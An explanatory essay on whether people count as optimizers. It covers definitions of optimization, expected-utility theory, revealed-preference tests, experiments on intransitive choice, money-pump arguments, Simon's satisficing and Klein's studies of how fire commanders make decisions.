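# Whether people are optimizers, and what has to be narrowed and measured before anything can be optimized

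## What it means to call something an optimizer

To optimize is to find the available option that scores best by a stated standard. A delivery firm does it when it looks for the shortest route through forty addresses, and an engineer does it when she looks for the lightest beam that will carry the load. The noun "optimizer" is looser. Economists apply it to shoppers and firms, biologists to plants and animals, and AI researchers to computer programs, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether people are optimizers, and a fair part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

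### The parts of an optimization problem

An optimization problem has options, constraints that rule some of the options out, and an objective, which is the rule for ranking whatever remains. Let X be the set of options that meet the constraints, and let f be a function that gives each of them a number. The problem is then:

*choose x in X to maximize f(x)*

Textbooks often write it as minimizing a cost instead, which is equivalent because flipping the sign turns the lowest cost into the highest score. *Efficiency Is the Enemy*, a chapter of Stanford course notes, gives the usual form (minimize f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ, with one inequality for each constraint) and then criticizes textbooks for not explaining how to put a real problem into that form. The chapter borrows a list that adds one more entry, the actor, meaning whoever makes the choice. The actor matters when, for example, two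 people who work at opposite ends of a city look for a home together, because the best home for one may not be the best for the other.

Take a tenant who has to choose between two flats. The far flat costs £900 a month and lies 50 minutes from her work; the near flat costs £1,100 and lies 20 minutes away. She goes in twenty days a month, which makes forty trips, so the near flat saves her 20 hours of travel for £200 of extra rent. The two flats are her options. Her constraint might be a ceiling of £1,200 on rent, which both flats pass. Her objective might be to keep down a total monthly cost that puts some price v on each hour of travel:

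*cost = rent + v × hours travelled*

If an hour is worth £15 to her, the near flat costs less overall, at £1,300 against £1,400. If an hour is worth £5, the far flat costs less, at about £1,067 against £1,167. At £10 an hour, they cost the same. The arithmetic is simple, but she can't use it to work out what an hour of her time is worth.

She may also not see the commute as something a lower price can make up for. If she won't commute for more than 45 minutes, the far flat drops out however cheap it is, and the commute belongs among her constraints. *Efficiency Is the Enemy* asks, "Do trade-offs actually trade off?" The chapter also says that a function like f can exist only if her ranking is complete (for any two flats, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers a first flat to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third). Transitivity might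 fail when she is ranking thirty flats, though it hardly can with two.

### Three claims in one word

Suppose she takes the near flat. Someone who calls her an optimizer might mean that her choice is consistent with maximizing some function. It is, because any v above £10 produces that choice. This makes her an optimizer in description but leaves open how she decided, and she may have taken the flat because she liked its front door.

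Or they might mean that she, or some process in her brain, listed the flats, scored each against an objective and chose the best. That would make her an optimizer in process. Her choice alone can't establish this, because it is a claim about the mechanism that produced the choice.

Or they might mean that a process that selects on a score shaped her, as natural selection favoured those of her ancestors who left more descendants. In that sense she is a product of optimization, however she now chooses a flat.

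The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished the first two. He called behaviour substantively rational when it suits given goals within given limits. His example is the cheapest diet that stays within a set of nutritional limits. The goals and circumstances determine the right shopping basket, so the theory doesn't cover how the shopper arrives at it. His other term, procedural rationality, concerns how she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the work of Paul Samuelson, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s shifted economists' attention from how people reason to what they choose.

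AI researchers have tended to define optimizers by their mechanism. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. They argue that behaviour is not an adequate test, because a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without running any search; the search was done by the person who designed it. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, agrees and treats agency as a fact about how a system works internally.

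The bottle cap also shows that the descriptive claim can be trivially true. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can always write down a function that assigns 1 to whatever an object does and 0 to everything else. Even a brick maximizes such a function. So the claim that someone chooses as if she were maximizing a function is informative only if her choices could have failed to fit that function.

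Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* requires more than a fit. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A room with a working thermostat qualifies, because if somebody opens a window, the temperature drops and then recovers. A capped bottle presumably doesn't, because spilled water does not return to it.

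### A thermostat, a chess program and a sunflower

A thermostat is the clearest case of something that is an optimizer only by description. It turns the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room rises above it, which roughly fits minimizing the difference between the two temperatures. The fit is inexact because radiators stay hot for a while, so a true minimizer would switch the heating off early. The thermostat has a sensor and a switch, and it doesn't list or score options. It doesn't need a history of selection either. Manufacturers do compare designs, but a hobbyist who wired a metal strip to a boiler and got it right the first time would have a thermostat that behaved the same way.

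A chess program's process is visible in its code. The program generates legal moves, follows each one some way ahead, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move with the best score. Its play may still not maximize anything worth naming. An early, hand-written program that looks two moves ahead and counts pieces will take a pawn even if that gets it mated four moves later, so its moves don't maximize its chances of winning. Nobody can list the moves that do, because the optimal strategy for chess is unknown, as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2004) points out. The program also wasn't produced by selection on a score, because the programmer chose the value of each piece himself.

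A program that searches everything within its reach and takes the best option will always fit its own scoring rule, so an optimizer in process can normally be described as one too. That description may fail when the search is imperfect. Under a clock, the program may choose one move after a second's search and another after ten, and no single ranking of the moves fits both choices. The description may also fail when it concerns the world outside the program. A comment on Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, an essay on what "optimizer" should mean, points out that search takes place inside a model of the world, and if the model is wrong, the system may optimize nothing in its surroundings.

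Sunflowers are harder to classify. The young head follows the sun from east to west by day and swings back before sunrise. When flowering begins, about sixty days after sowing, the head stops tracking and usually stays facing east, according to *Sunflower inflorescences absorb maximum light energy if they face east*. *East‐facing Helianthus annuus has maximal number and mass of kernel‐filled seeds* attributes this to the plant's internal clock and cues from its surroundings, a mechanism that doesn't involve comparing east with south. East-facing heads carry the most and the heaviest filled seeds, which is the kind of advantage natural selection can act on. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants in general as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, though they warn that their comparison with evolution won't stand up to intense scrutiny.

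So the sunflower is a product of optimization without being an optimizer in process. We can be confident that selection shaped the plant and still not know what it selected for. If the plant's behaviour maximizes anything, the best candidate is light absorption. According to the calculation in *Sunflower inflorescences absorb maximum light energy if they face east*, a mature head absorbs the most light facing east wherever afternoons are cloudier than mornings, as they are in eastern North America, where people first domesticated the plant. But individual heads stray from east by as much as 90 degrees. Mature sunflowers also face east around the world, presumably including places with cloudy mornings, where the same calculation would count against facing east. *Regional prevailing wind directions cannot explain the global east facing* lists at least eight proposed benefits of facing east,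 including cooler heads, quicker drying of the morning dew and fewer seeds lost to birds, and notes that researchers had so far tested only two.

Demski would rather not reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search, though he doesn't claim that those who do so are wrong. He separates selection, in which a process can try many options and get feedback on each before settling on one, from control, in which a system gets one path through the world and every step counts. Our tenant can read forty listings, but she will live through only one tenancy. Search-based definitions cover selection but leave out things like plants, which he regards as very complex thermostats that can achieve complicated goals without an explicit internal target. He also observes that the strongest controllers anyone knows how to build, including chess programs, use search internally. Anyone who calls something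 an optimizer still has to say which claim they are making.

### Two theses about people

The two theses in dispute are that people do not optimize by default and that an objective must be narrowed and quantified before anyone can optimize it.

Gigerenzer is among the best-known defenders of the view that people don't ordinarily decide by optimizing. In *Towards a Rational Theory of Heuristics* (2016), he calls for a theory of how individuals and institutions actually decide that goes beyond "as-if" accounts of maximizing. He takes up this task from Simon, whose alternative was satisficing, which means searching until something is good enough. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* goes further, arguing that rational people don't have goals at all and instead act within practices such as mathematics or friendship, which have their own standards of doing well.

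On the other side, Hubinger and colleagues say outright that human brains run goal-directed optimization algorithms. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy paper, revises the concept of optimizing so that it no longer makes absurd demands on the chooser. *Is choosing your favorite an optimization problem* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, considers a man buying a cordless drill who limits the time he spends on research. He wants the best combination of drill, price, delivery time and hours spent reading reviews, rather than the best drill, and the post concludes that this is "still an optimization problem". Beren's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* takes a position in between, treating humans as a hybrid that partly computes the best option directly and partly does something else.

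Some of these people do not disagree with each other. An economist who says only that choices fit the maximizing of a function can accept everything Gigerenzer says about how people decide. Everyone in the dispute can also accept that natural selection shaped human beings, which tells us little about how a tenant picks a flat. Hubinger and colleagues themselves mention people who decide not to have children, a choice that does very badly by evolution's standard.

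The main disagreement is about process, and it depends heavily on the words "by default". Hubinger and colleagues claim only that human behaviour is *not merely* the running of heuristics. Both sides could fairly cite a tenant who uses a spreadsheet to compare flats but buys the same bread every week without thinking. The drill buyer is a more contested example. The post says he has to evaluate some sort of preference function over those combinations. If he does, he is an optimizer in process. If he just gets bored and clicks "buy", an observer can still find a function that makes his stopping point optimal, but the buyer didn't evaluate that function himself.

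The thesis about objectives combines two operations, narrowing and quantifying, that the example of the flats separates. The tenant narrows her objective when she leaves out the light, the noise and the neighbours, and quantifies it when she puts a price on an hour of travel. She could do either without the other, for example by ranking flats on quietness alone without using numbers. Gigerenzer supports the part about narrowing. He argues that where no one can find the best option in the real situation, one has to simplify the situation until an optimum exists, which may mean studying tic-tac-toe instead of chess. The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the philosopher Richard Schuldenfrei defend both parts. In their book *Choose Wisely*, which Behavioral Scientist's *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions* introduces, they object that rational choice theory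 requires people to quantify a decision in a way that leaves out much of it.

The case against calling people optimizers starts from decision theory, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, preferences come before the numbers that represent them. If a person's comparisons meet certain conditions, a theorist can represent them with numbers that the person has never thought of. The drill buyer also casts doubt on the claim that an objective has to be narrowed before it can be optimized, since taking his search time into account made his objective wider.

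Whether something must be narrowed and measured before it can be optimized depends on what optimizing means. If it means only that choices fit a function, the theorist can supply the function afterwards, and the chooser need not have narrowed or measured anything. If it means a process, something has to score the options, and whatever the scoring can't register doesn't affect the result. The scores may not have to be numbers, because a tenant choosing between two flats needs only to judge one better than the other. Natural selection shaped the sunflower without anyone writing down an objective, but engineers must choose a numerical score before they train a neural network. The thesis looks strongest when, as in the engineers' case, someone has to state the objective before the search can start.

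## Whether human choices can be described as maximizing something

Decision theorists have worked out fairly exactly when a person's choices can be described as maximizing some function. Anyone whose choices fit such a description is an optimizer in the descriptive sense.

### How preferences become numbers

A utility function is easy to construct when choices involve no risk. Suppose our tenant ranks the near flat first, the far flat second and her present room last. Any three numbers in descending order, such as 3, 2 and 1, give her a utility function, and 300, 2 and 1 work equally well because only the order matters. Her ranking only has to be complete and transitive.

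The numbers carry more information when choices involve risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put four conditions on preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Completeness and transitivity are the same as before, but now apply to lotteries. Continuity means that if a person ranks one outcome above a second and the second above a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as getting the middle one for certain. Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same chance of the same third lottery doesn't change her preference.

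To build the function, give the near flat a utility of 1 and her present room a utility of 0. Then offer her a gamble between those two and raise the chance of the near flat until she finds the gamble exactly as good as the far flat for certain. If that happens at 70 per cent, the far flat has a utility of 0.7. Now suppose a landlord offers to toss a coin between the two flats. By independence, the theorist can replace the far flat in this offer with the gamble she finds equally good, so the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. In other words, it is as good to her as an 85 per cent chance of the near flat. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the near flat, and she prefers whichever lottery gives the higher one. So her preferences fit the maximizing of

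*expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …*

where each p is a probability and each u(x) is the utility of an outcome.

Utility doesn't have to be proportional to money. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) describes a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that this is because people care about expected utility rather than expected money.

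The four conditions can fail, and critics have attacked independence most. In the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many of those who took the certain million now choose the chance of $5 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so no expected-utility function fits both choices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ever Since Allais* that theorists mostly responded by weakening independence and keeping the other conditions.

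### A function that fits anything

The brick in the last section maximized a function that gave the highest value to whatever the brick did. A function can be built the same way for people, even those who break the conditions. Suppose the tenant picks flat A over B, B over C, and C over A. No function on the flats alone can fit these choices, because it would have to rank A above itself. But a theorist can redescribe her options as "A when the alternative is B", "B when the alternative is C", and so on. A function that gives 1 to the three options she picked and 0 to the three she didn't then fits perfectly. If she had made the opposite choice each time, the theorist could have fitted those choices equally well by swapping the 1s and 0s.

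*The eureka fallacy of optimization*, a blog post, describes an informal version of this move. Its writer had agreed to mentor a young academic at another university and denies having done it for favours, his CV or his reputation. An imagined defender of rational choice replies that he was following a norm that evolved to keep people's commitments in reasonable balance. This explanation is vaguer, and it concerns years of cultural change rather than the few seconds in which he decided. Many other stories would explain the decision equally well. The post concludes that anyone who explains behaviour as optimization has to show that optimization is happening, which is a fair demand if the claim is about the process of deciding. Someone who claims only that the choices fit a function has less to show, but must say beforehand which functions count.

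Economists who study purchases usually require a single function to cover all of a person's choices and to depend only on what she ends up with. They also require the function to be increasing, so that more is better. Without this last requirement, any choices would count as maximizing, because every choice maximizes a function that gives all bundles of goods the same number.

### Afriat's test

The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that these restrictions make the claim testable. When someone buys one bundle and could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more, since she could have bought the other and had money left over. These comparisons can form chains. Afriat's theorem, in its modern form, is that a finite list of purchases at known prices fits the maximizing of some continuous,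 increasing function if and only if it contains no contradictory chain. This means that whenever the purchases reveal, directly or through a chain, that she likes x at least as much as y, she never bought y when x was cheaper.

A hypothetical shopper buys two apples and four pears when apples cost £1 and pears cost £2. When apples cost £2 and pears cost £1, she buys four apples and two pears.

| Prices | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
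|---|---|---|
| Apples £1, pears £2 | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| Apples £2, pears £1 | £8 | £10 (bought) |

A shopper twice bought one bundle of apples and pears when another would have saved her £2. Her first purchase reveals that she strictly prefers two apples and four pears to the other bundle, and her second reveals the opposite preference. No function that increases with the amounts of apples and pears fits both purchases.

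Afriat also proposed a measure of how bad such a contradiction is, called the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we pretend she had only a fraction of her money each time, and count a bundle as rejected only if it fits within that smaller budget. Both £8 bundles count with the full £10, but neither counts with less than £8. At exactly £8, the two bundles merely look as good as each other, which isn't a contradiction. The largest fraction that removes the problem is therefore 0.8, and that is her score, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper. Roughly speaking, her inconsistency may be wasting up to a fifth of her budget.

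A score of 1 can also be easy to get. If prices never changed and only her income did, her choices could hardly contradict each other as long as she spent everything, even if she chose at random. So experimenters vary the prices a lot and compare people's scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random.

### How people score

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices on a computer. For each choice, the screen showed a sloping line, and the person picked a spot on it. Each spot was a different way of splitting points between a blue account and a red account, and the slope set how many points in one account had to be given up to get one more in the other. The computer then picked one account with equal odds, and only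 the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid one euro for every four points that counted in that round.

The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Choi and colleagues found no contradictions in the choices of 269 people (22.8 per cent), and 534 people (45.2 per cent) scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian had suggested. The 25,000 simulated random choosers averaged 0.659. More than half of the real people scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 per cent of the simulated ones. So most participants were much more consistent than random choosers, but most were not exact maximizers. There's no natural cut-off between the two, and the index can mislead, because one large contradiction can lower it more than many small ones.

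The scores also seem to reflect something outside the laboratory. After adjusting for income, education and other factors, Choi and colleagues found that households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth for each standard deviation higher that the person in charge of their finances scored. They interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make decisions. The correlation comes from a few hundred households, and unmeasured differences between them could still explain some of it, though adding further controls changed it little.

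Choices can score high without being sensible. Someone who put every point into the blue account on every round would score a perfect 1, because her choices maximize the number of blue points. Yet the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points were more expensive, she could have had more points at the same odds by choosing the other account. To catch this, the researchers added a copy of each person's choices with the colours swapped, on the assumption that colour shouldn't matter. The average score fell to 0.733. They also acknowledge that people may be consistent because they follow a simple rule instead of solving a hard problem. For example, someone who always splits the points equally will look like an extremely cautious maximizer, even if she never compared the options.

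Dembo and colleagues ran a harder test, in which 168 students at two Californian universities each made 50 choices among three accounts. The researchers tightened the restrictions on the function in two steps. The middle requirement in the table below rules out choosing a gamble that is worse regardless of one's attitude to risk, such as putting fewer tokens into the cheaper of two accounts that are equally likely to pay.

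| What the function has to be like | Exactly consistent | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Also never favours a plainly worse gamble | 0% | 28.0% |
| Also has the expected-utility form | 0% | 16.1% |

For 85.1 per cent of the students, the gap between perfect consistency and the middle requirement was wider than the gap between the middle requirement and expected utility. So independence, the condition theorists have focused on since Allais, was the smaller problem. The students mostly failed conditions that rival theories share with expected utility. Dembo and colleagues also simulated people who chose at random except that they met the middle requirement. More than 80 per cent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two accounts, but only about 20 per cent did with three. A high score in the older two-account experiments is therefore weak evidence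 that people maximize expected utility.

### Preferences that run in a circle

An inconsistent shopper may just have made a mistake. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) looked for people whose preferences are predictably circular. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes the five lotteries he used, which ran in equal steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4. He expected some people to ignore a difference of 1 in 24 and choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring lotteries, but to choose the better odds when comparing the first and fifth, because that difference would be too large to ignore. They would then prefer the first lottery to the second, the second to the third and so on down to the fifth, but the fifth to the first.

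Tversky began with 18 students and kept the eight whose early choices leaned toward intransitivity. Those eight chose between the lotteries in each of ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so he counted a student as preferring one lottery to another if she chose it more than half the time. By his statistical test, five of the eight had intransitive preferences.

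Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to counting majorities. They imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks three places A, B, C; on Wednesdays B, C, A; and on Fridays C, A, B. Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though her ranking is transitive every day.

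They propose a different test, which allows someone's ranking to vary as long as it is transitive at each moment. In that case, the probabilities of her choices must satisfy

*P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1*

for every three options. The professor just passes, at 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague who chose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time and A over C only 70 per cent of the time would fail, at 1.1, although his majorities look perfectly orderly.

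Tversky's statistics were also flawed. After Iverson and Falmagne corrected them in 1985, only one of the eight students still significantly violated Tversky's condition. The inequality proposed by Regenwetter and colleagues fits the choices of at least six of the eight. They also applied it to 107 data sets from groups of people and found four significant violations, about as many as chance alone would produce.

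However, the same data can fit both a transitive model and an intransitive one. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's study and four later versions of it, with 116 participants in all, by fitting models of how intransitive choices might arise. For about 35 per cent of participants, they found strong evidence for a model that violates Tversky's majority condition. For about 23 per cent, the favoured model also violated the stricter inequality. Both figures include the 26 people whom two of the studies had screened out early, counting them as showing no violation. Researchers disagree on whether Tversky's pattern replicates. Ranyard and colleagues say it has done so several times, while *Risky decision making* lists recent attempts that failed. Transitive preferences can probably describe most people in these experiments, even though the lotteries were chosen to provoke intransitive choices,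 but they describe a minority badly.

We can preserve transitivity by assuming that a person's ranking changes from one trial to the next, but then the person isn't maximizing a single fixed function of the lotteries. The professor's ranking also changes, but one function, closeness to her last classroom, describes her choices for the whole term, and anyone can check where she has just taught. Nobody has a comparable record of the moods of Tversky's students, so we can't check a similar explanation of their choices.

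### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The way an experimenter asks the question can also reverse a preference. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) used pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. A typical pair in this line of research offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 or a 33 per cent chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise, so the two bets are worth about the same on average. In their first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair and later stated the lowest price they would sell each bet for. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

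If choices and selling prices both reveal what someone prefers, these students preferred each of the two bets to the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect was an artefact and repeated the experiment in 1979 with real payments, but the reversals persisted. One explanation is that people set a price by starting from the size of the prize, but attend more to the odds when choosing between bets.

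A theorist can still recover a function by letting it depend on how the experimenter asked the question. Choi and colleagues point out that choices will fit a function with a hidden factor as long as that factor stays fixed, but may not fit once it changes. Adding the form of the question is defensible if the function then predicts new choices. If the theorist adds it only after seeing the reversal, the triviality objection applies again.

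### What choices leave open about goals

Even if the tenant's choices fit a function, her behaviour alone can't establish that the function captures what she wants, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018. They divide an agent into a reward, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is how it turns its wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. If the tenant takes the near flat, she may want it and choose well, she may hate it and choose as badly as possible, or she may want nothing and have a planner that produces "take the near flat" regardless.

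Picking the simplest explanation of someone's choices doesn't settle what they prefer, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. If someone chooses a flat, the sensible explanation is that they like it and choose well. Only two minus signs, one on their preferences and one on how they choose, turn them into a terrible chooser who hates it. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) put the result in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a bias towards simpler models can't rule out that people are acting to *minimize* the satisfaction of their preferences.

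The problem is easy to see in a formula that machine-learning researchers often use to infer what people want:

*P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])*

Here P(c) is the probability of making choice c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. A β of zero means choosing at random, and a very large β means almost always choosing the best. If the near flat's utility is 1 higher than the far flat's and β is 1, the tenant picks the near flat about 73 per cent of the time. But a utility gap of 2 with a β of ½ gives the same 73 per cent, and so does a gap of −1 with a β of −1, which describes someone who prefers the far flat but usually picks the near one. Researchers rule out the last case by assuming that β is positive, which is surely right about most people but can't be confirmed from the tenant's choices of flat.

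People make such assumptions about each other all the time. When a chess player loses her queen and groans, we infer that she was trying to win. The groan is evidence of this only because we already assume that people groan when things go badly for them.

### Whether people ought to be consistent

Some defenders of utility theory are less interested in whether people meet the conditions than in whether they should. Their best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose the tenant prefers flat A to B, B to C, and C to A, and currently holds the lease on A. The argument then goes like this:

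1. If she strictly prefers one flat to another, she will pay some small sum, say £10, to swap.
2. Her preferences stay the same throughout, and she judges each offer only by comparing the two flats in it.
3. An agent offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at £10 a swap.
4. She therefore accepts all three, and ends up with A again and £30 less, when she could have kept both the flat and the money.
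5. It is irrational to have preferences that lead to a certain loss one could have avoided.
6. So it is irrational to have preferences that go round in a circle.

A trader can profit from the shopper's choices of apples and pears in the same way. The trader buys each bundle for £8 at the prices that make it cheap and sells it to the shopper for £10 at the prices that make it expensive, making £2 on each of the two bundles, or £4 a round. Choi and colleagues describe an index that measures inconsistency by this kind of profit.

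The second premise is the weak one. If the tenant sees all three offers coming, she can refuse the first and keep her circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson responds with more elaborate pumps meant to work on people who plan ahead.

Even a successful money-pump argument against cyclic preferences doesn't establish that people must maximize expected utility, which also requires completeness, continuity and independence. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems cited to fill this gap do not show that everyone who isn't an expected-utility maximizer is open to exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes those three conditions and transitivity, and contains nothing about losing money.

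Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose the tenant has no settled preference between the near flat and a cottage, and £50 a month off the rent of either wouldn't give her one. She holds the near flat at the discount, swaps it for the cottage, and then swaps the cottage for the near flat at full rent. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she now pays £50 a month more for the same flat. Thornley answers that she can adopt a policy of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap and could still have no preference between the flat and the cottage.

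Gustafsson's defence of completeness relies on the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on what is still ahead. Her policy breaks this principle by letting a discount that is already gone affect whether she stays in the cottage. The principle is attractive when it stops people from spending more on something just because they have already spent money on it, but it is less attractive here, because remembering the discount keeps her from losing by the exchange. Anyone who accepts the principle will find her policy irrational. But the money pump gives her no reason to accept it, since she loses no money while following the policy.

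### The case against rational choice as a description

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Thornley about what rationality requires, and they also reject rational choice theory as an account of what people do. They grant that the theory has been enormously successful and that modern economics rests on it. Their paper is a broad survey with brief arguments, which they don't claim are decisive.

Their first complaint is that human errors are systematic. People react to how a question is framed, rely too much on the first number they hear, feel losses more than gains and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. The formula with β in it treats every departure from the best option as noise, which can lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. If a letting agent shows the tenant an overpriced flat first and she then overpays for the next one, someone using the formula will wrongly infer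 that she is fond of the second flat. More data won't correct this mistake if agents always show the overpriced flat first.

They also argue that many everyday decisions are too hard for anyone to solve exactly, so people rely on shortcuts. This counts against the idea that people choose by maximizing and, where the shortcuts give worse answers, against describing their choices as maximizing. The argument is weaker for small problems. Splitting points between two accounts isn't too hard to solve exactly, which may partly explain why the Dutch participants did so much better than chance. But Dembo and colleagues' students often chose plainly worse gambles, so this kind of difficulty can't fully explain why people fail to maximize.

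Their deepest objection is that a utility function leaves out the reasons people act on, from which they construct many of their preferences when they have to choose. Suppose the tenant wants the near flat because her father is ill and lives round the corner. A function that gives the near flat a higher number can fit every choice she makes this year. When her father recovers, her preference may vanish, and we could not have predicted that from the function. A defender could add her father's health to the function, which seems right, but he would have to learn about her reasons from something other than her ranking of flats.

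One alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend is resource rationality, which treats people as making the best use of limited time and limited powers of thought. People are still maximizing something, but the objective includes a penalty for the time and effort spent thinking, much as it did for the drill buyer's search time. Many apparent errors then become reasonable ways to save time and effort. But if theorists set the penalty at whatever level makes the choices come out optimal, the function can fit any choices. They have to measure the penalty independently of the choices they want to explain.

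## How people search, stop and choose

Measuring the time and effort that thinking takes requires an account of what people do while they think. Simon gave one in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He wrote that a maximizer has to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know what each option will lead to, or at least how likely each result is. He saw no evidence that people do these computations, or can do them, when a choice is at all complex. He relied on introspection and common experience himself, and allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind.

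### Settling for good enough

Simon proposed that people often choose roughly like this:

1. They divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might accept $15,000 or more and refuse anything less. Psychologists call this dividing line the aspiration level.
2. They look for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and gather only the information that bears on this.
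3. They examine options one at a time and take the first that passes.
4. If good options turn up easily, the aspiration level rises. If they don't, it falls, or the search widens to options nobody had considered.

The word "satisficing" came a year later, in a sequel about a simple animal that needs only food and wanders until it sees some.

Simon also lets each value have its own aspiration level, which helps when the values can't be measured in a common unit, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. Our tenant could decide to take the first flat that costs at most £1,200 and is within 45 minutes of her work, without working out what an hour of her time is worth. But she might take the near flat on Monday and miss a cheaper and closer one that comes up on Tuesday.

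In optimization notation, she has replaced "maximize f(x)" with "find an x for which f(x) is at least k", which turns her objective into another constraint. This can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. When he looked only for a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play from each of the two positions he tried.

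*We Are Optimizers* questions whether satisficing is so easy. It takes a real game at White's twentieth move and finds more than 50,000 possible sequences for the next three moves, counting both players' moves. But a player using Simon's procedure would skip nearly all of them. The paper has a point if the player wants a guarantee, because he would then have to check every reply his opponent could make. Simon also tried his own procedure on only two positions, which is thin evidence about how people play chess.

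### What fire commanders do

The psychologist Gary Klein set out to study life-and-death decisions. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first fire chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," and said he just followed protocol.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described at least one incident that had challenged him, and the interviewers then went back through it with him along a timeline. They counted a decision point wherever the officer could have done something else, even if no alternative had occurred to him, and found 156 in 32 incidents. Three of the incidents were stages of a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for about a week and was unlike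 anything the local crews had fought before.

| How the officer reached the decision | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar kind of situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Officers compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points, or just under 12 per cent, though elsewhere the researchers give the number as 16. The officers estimated that they had taken less than a minute at about 78 per cent of the points. They compared options much more often at the pumping station, where they had more time and less relevant experience and usually decided in groups.

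Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. A commander first matches what he sees to a kind of situation he knows, such as an ordinary house fire. The match gives him a usual response and expectations about what should happen next. If he doubts the response, he imagines carrying it out, then uses it, changes it or moves to the next one. If events don't fit his expectations, he reconsiders what kind of situation he is in. One officer hosed what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had too little effect. The house was also growing very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement.

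Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He thought of the standard harness, imagined fitting it and saw that turning her to face it would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second kind of strap for similar reasons, and then couldn't find a simple way to adapt it. His fourth idea was a ladder belt, which fastens from behind, and he ordered it. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared one idea with another. The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

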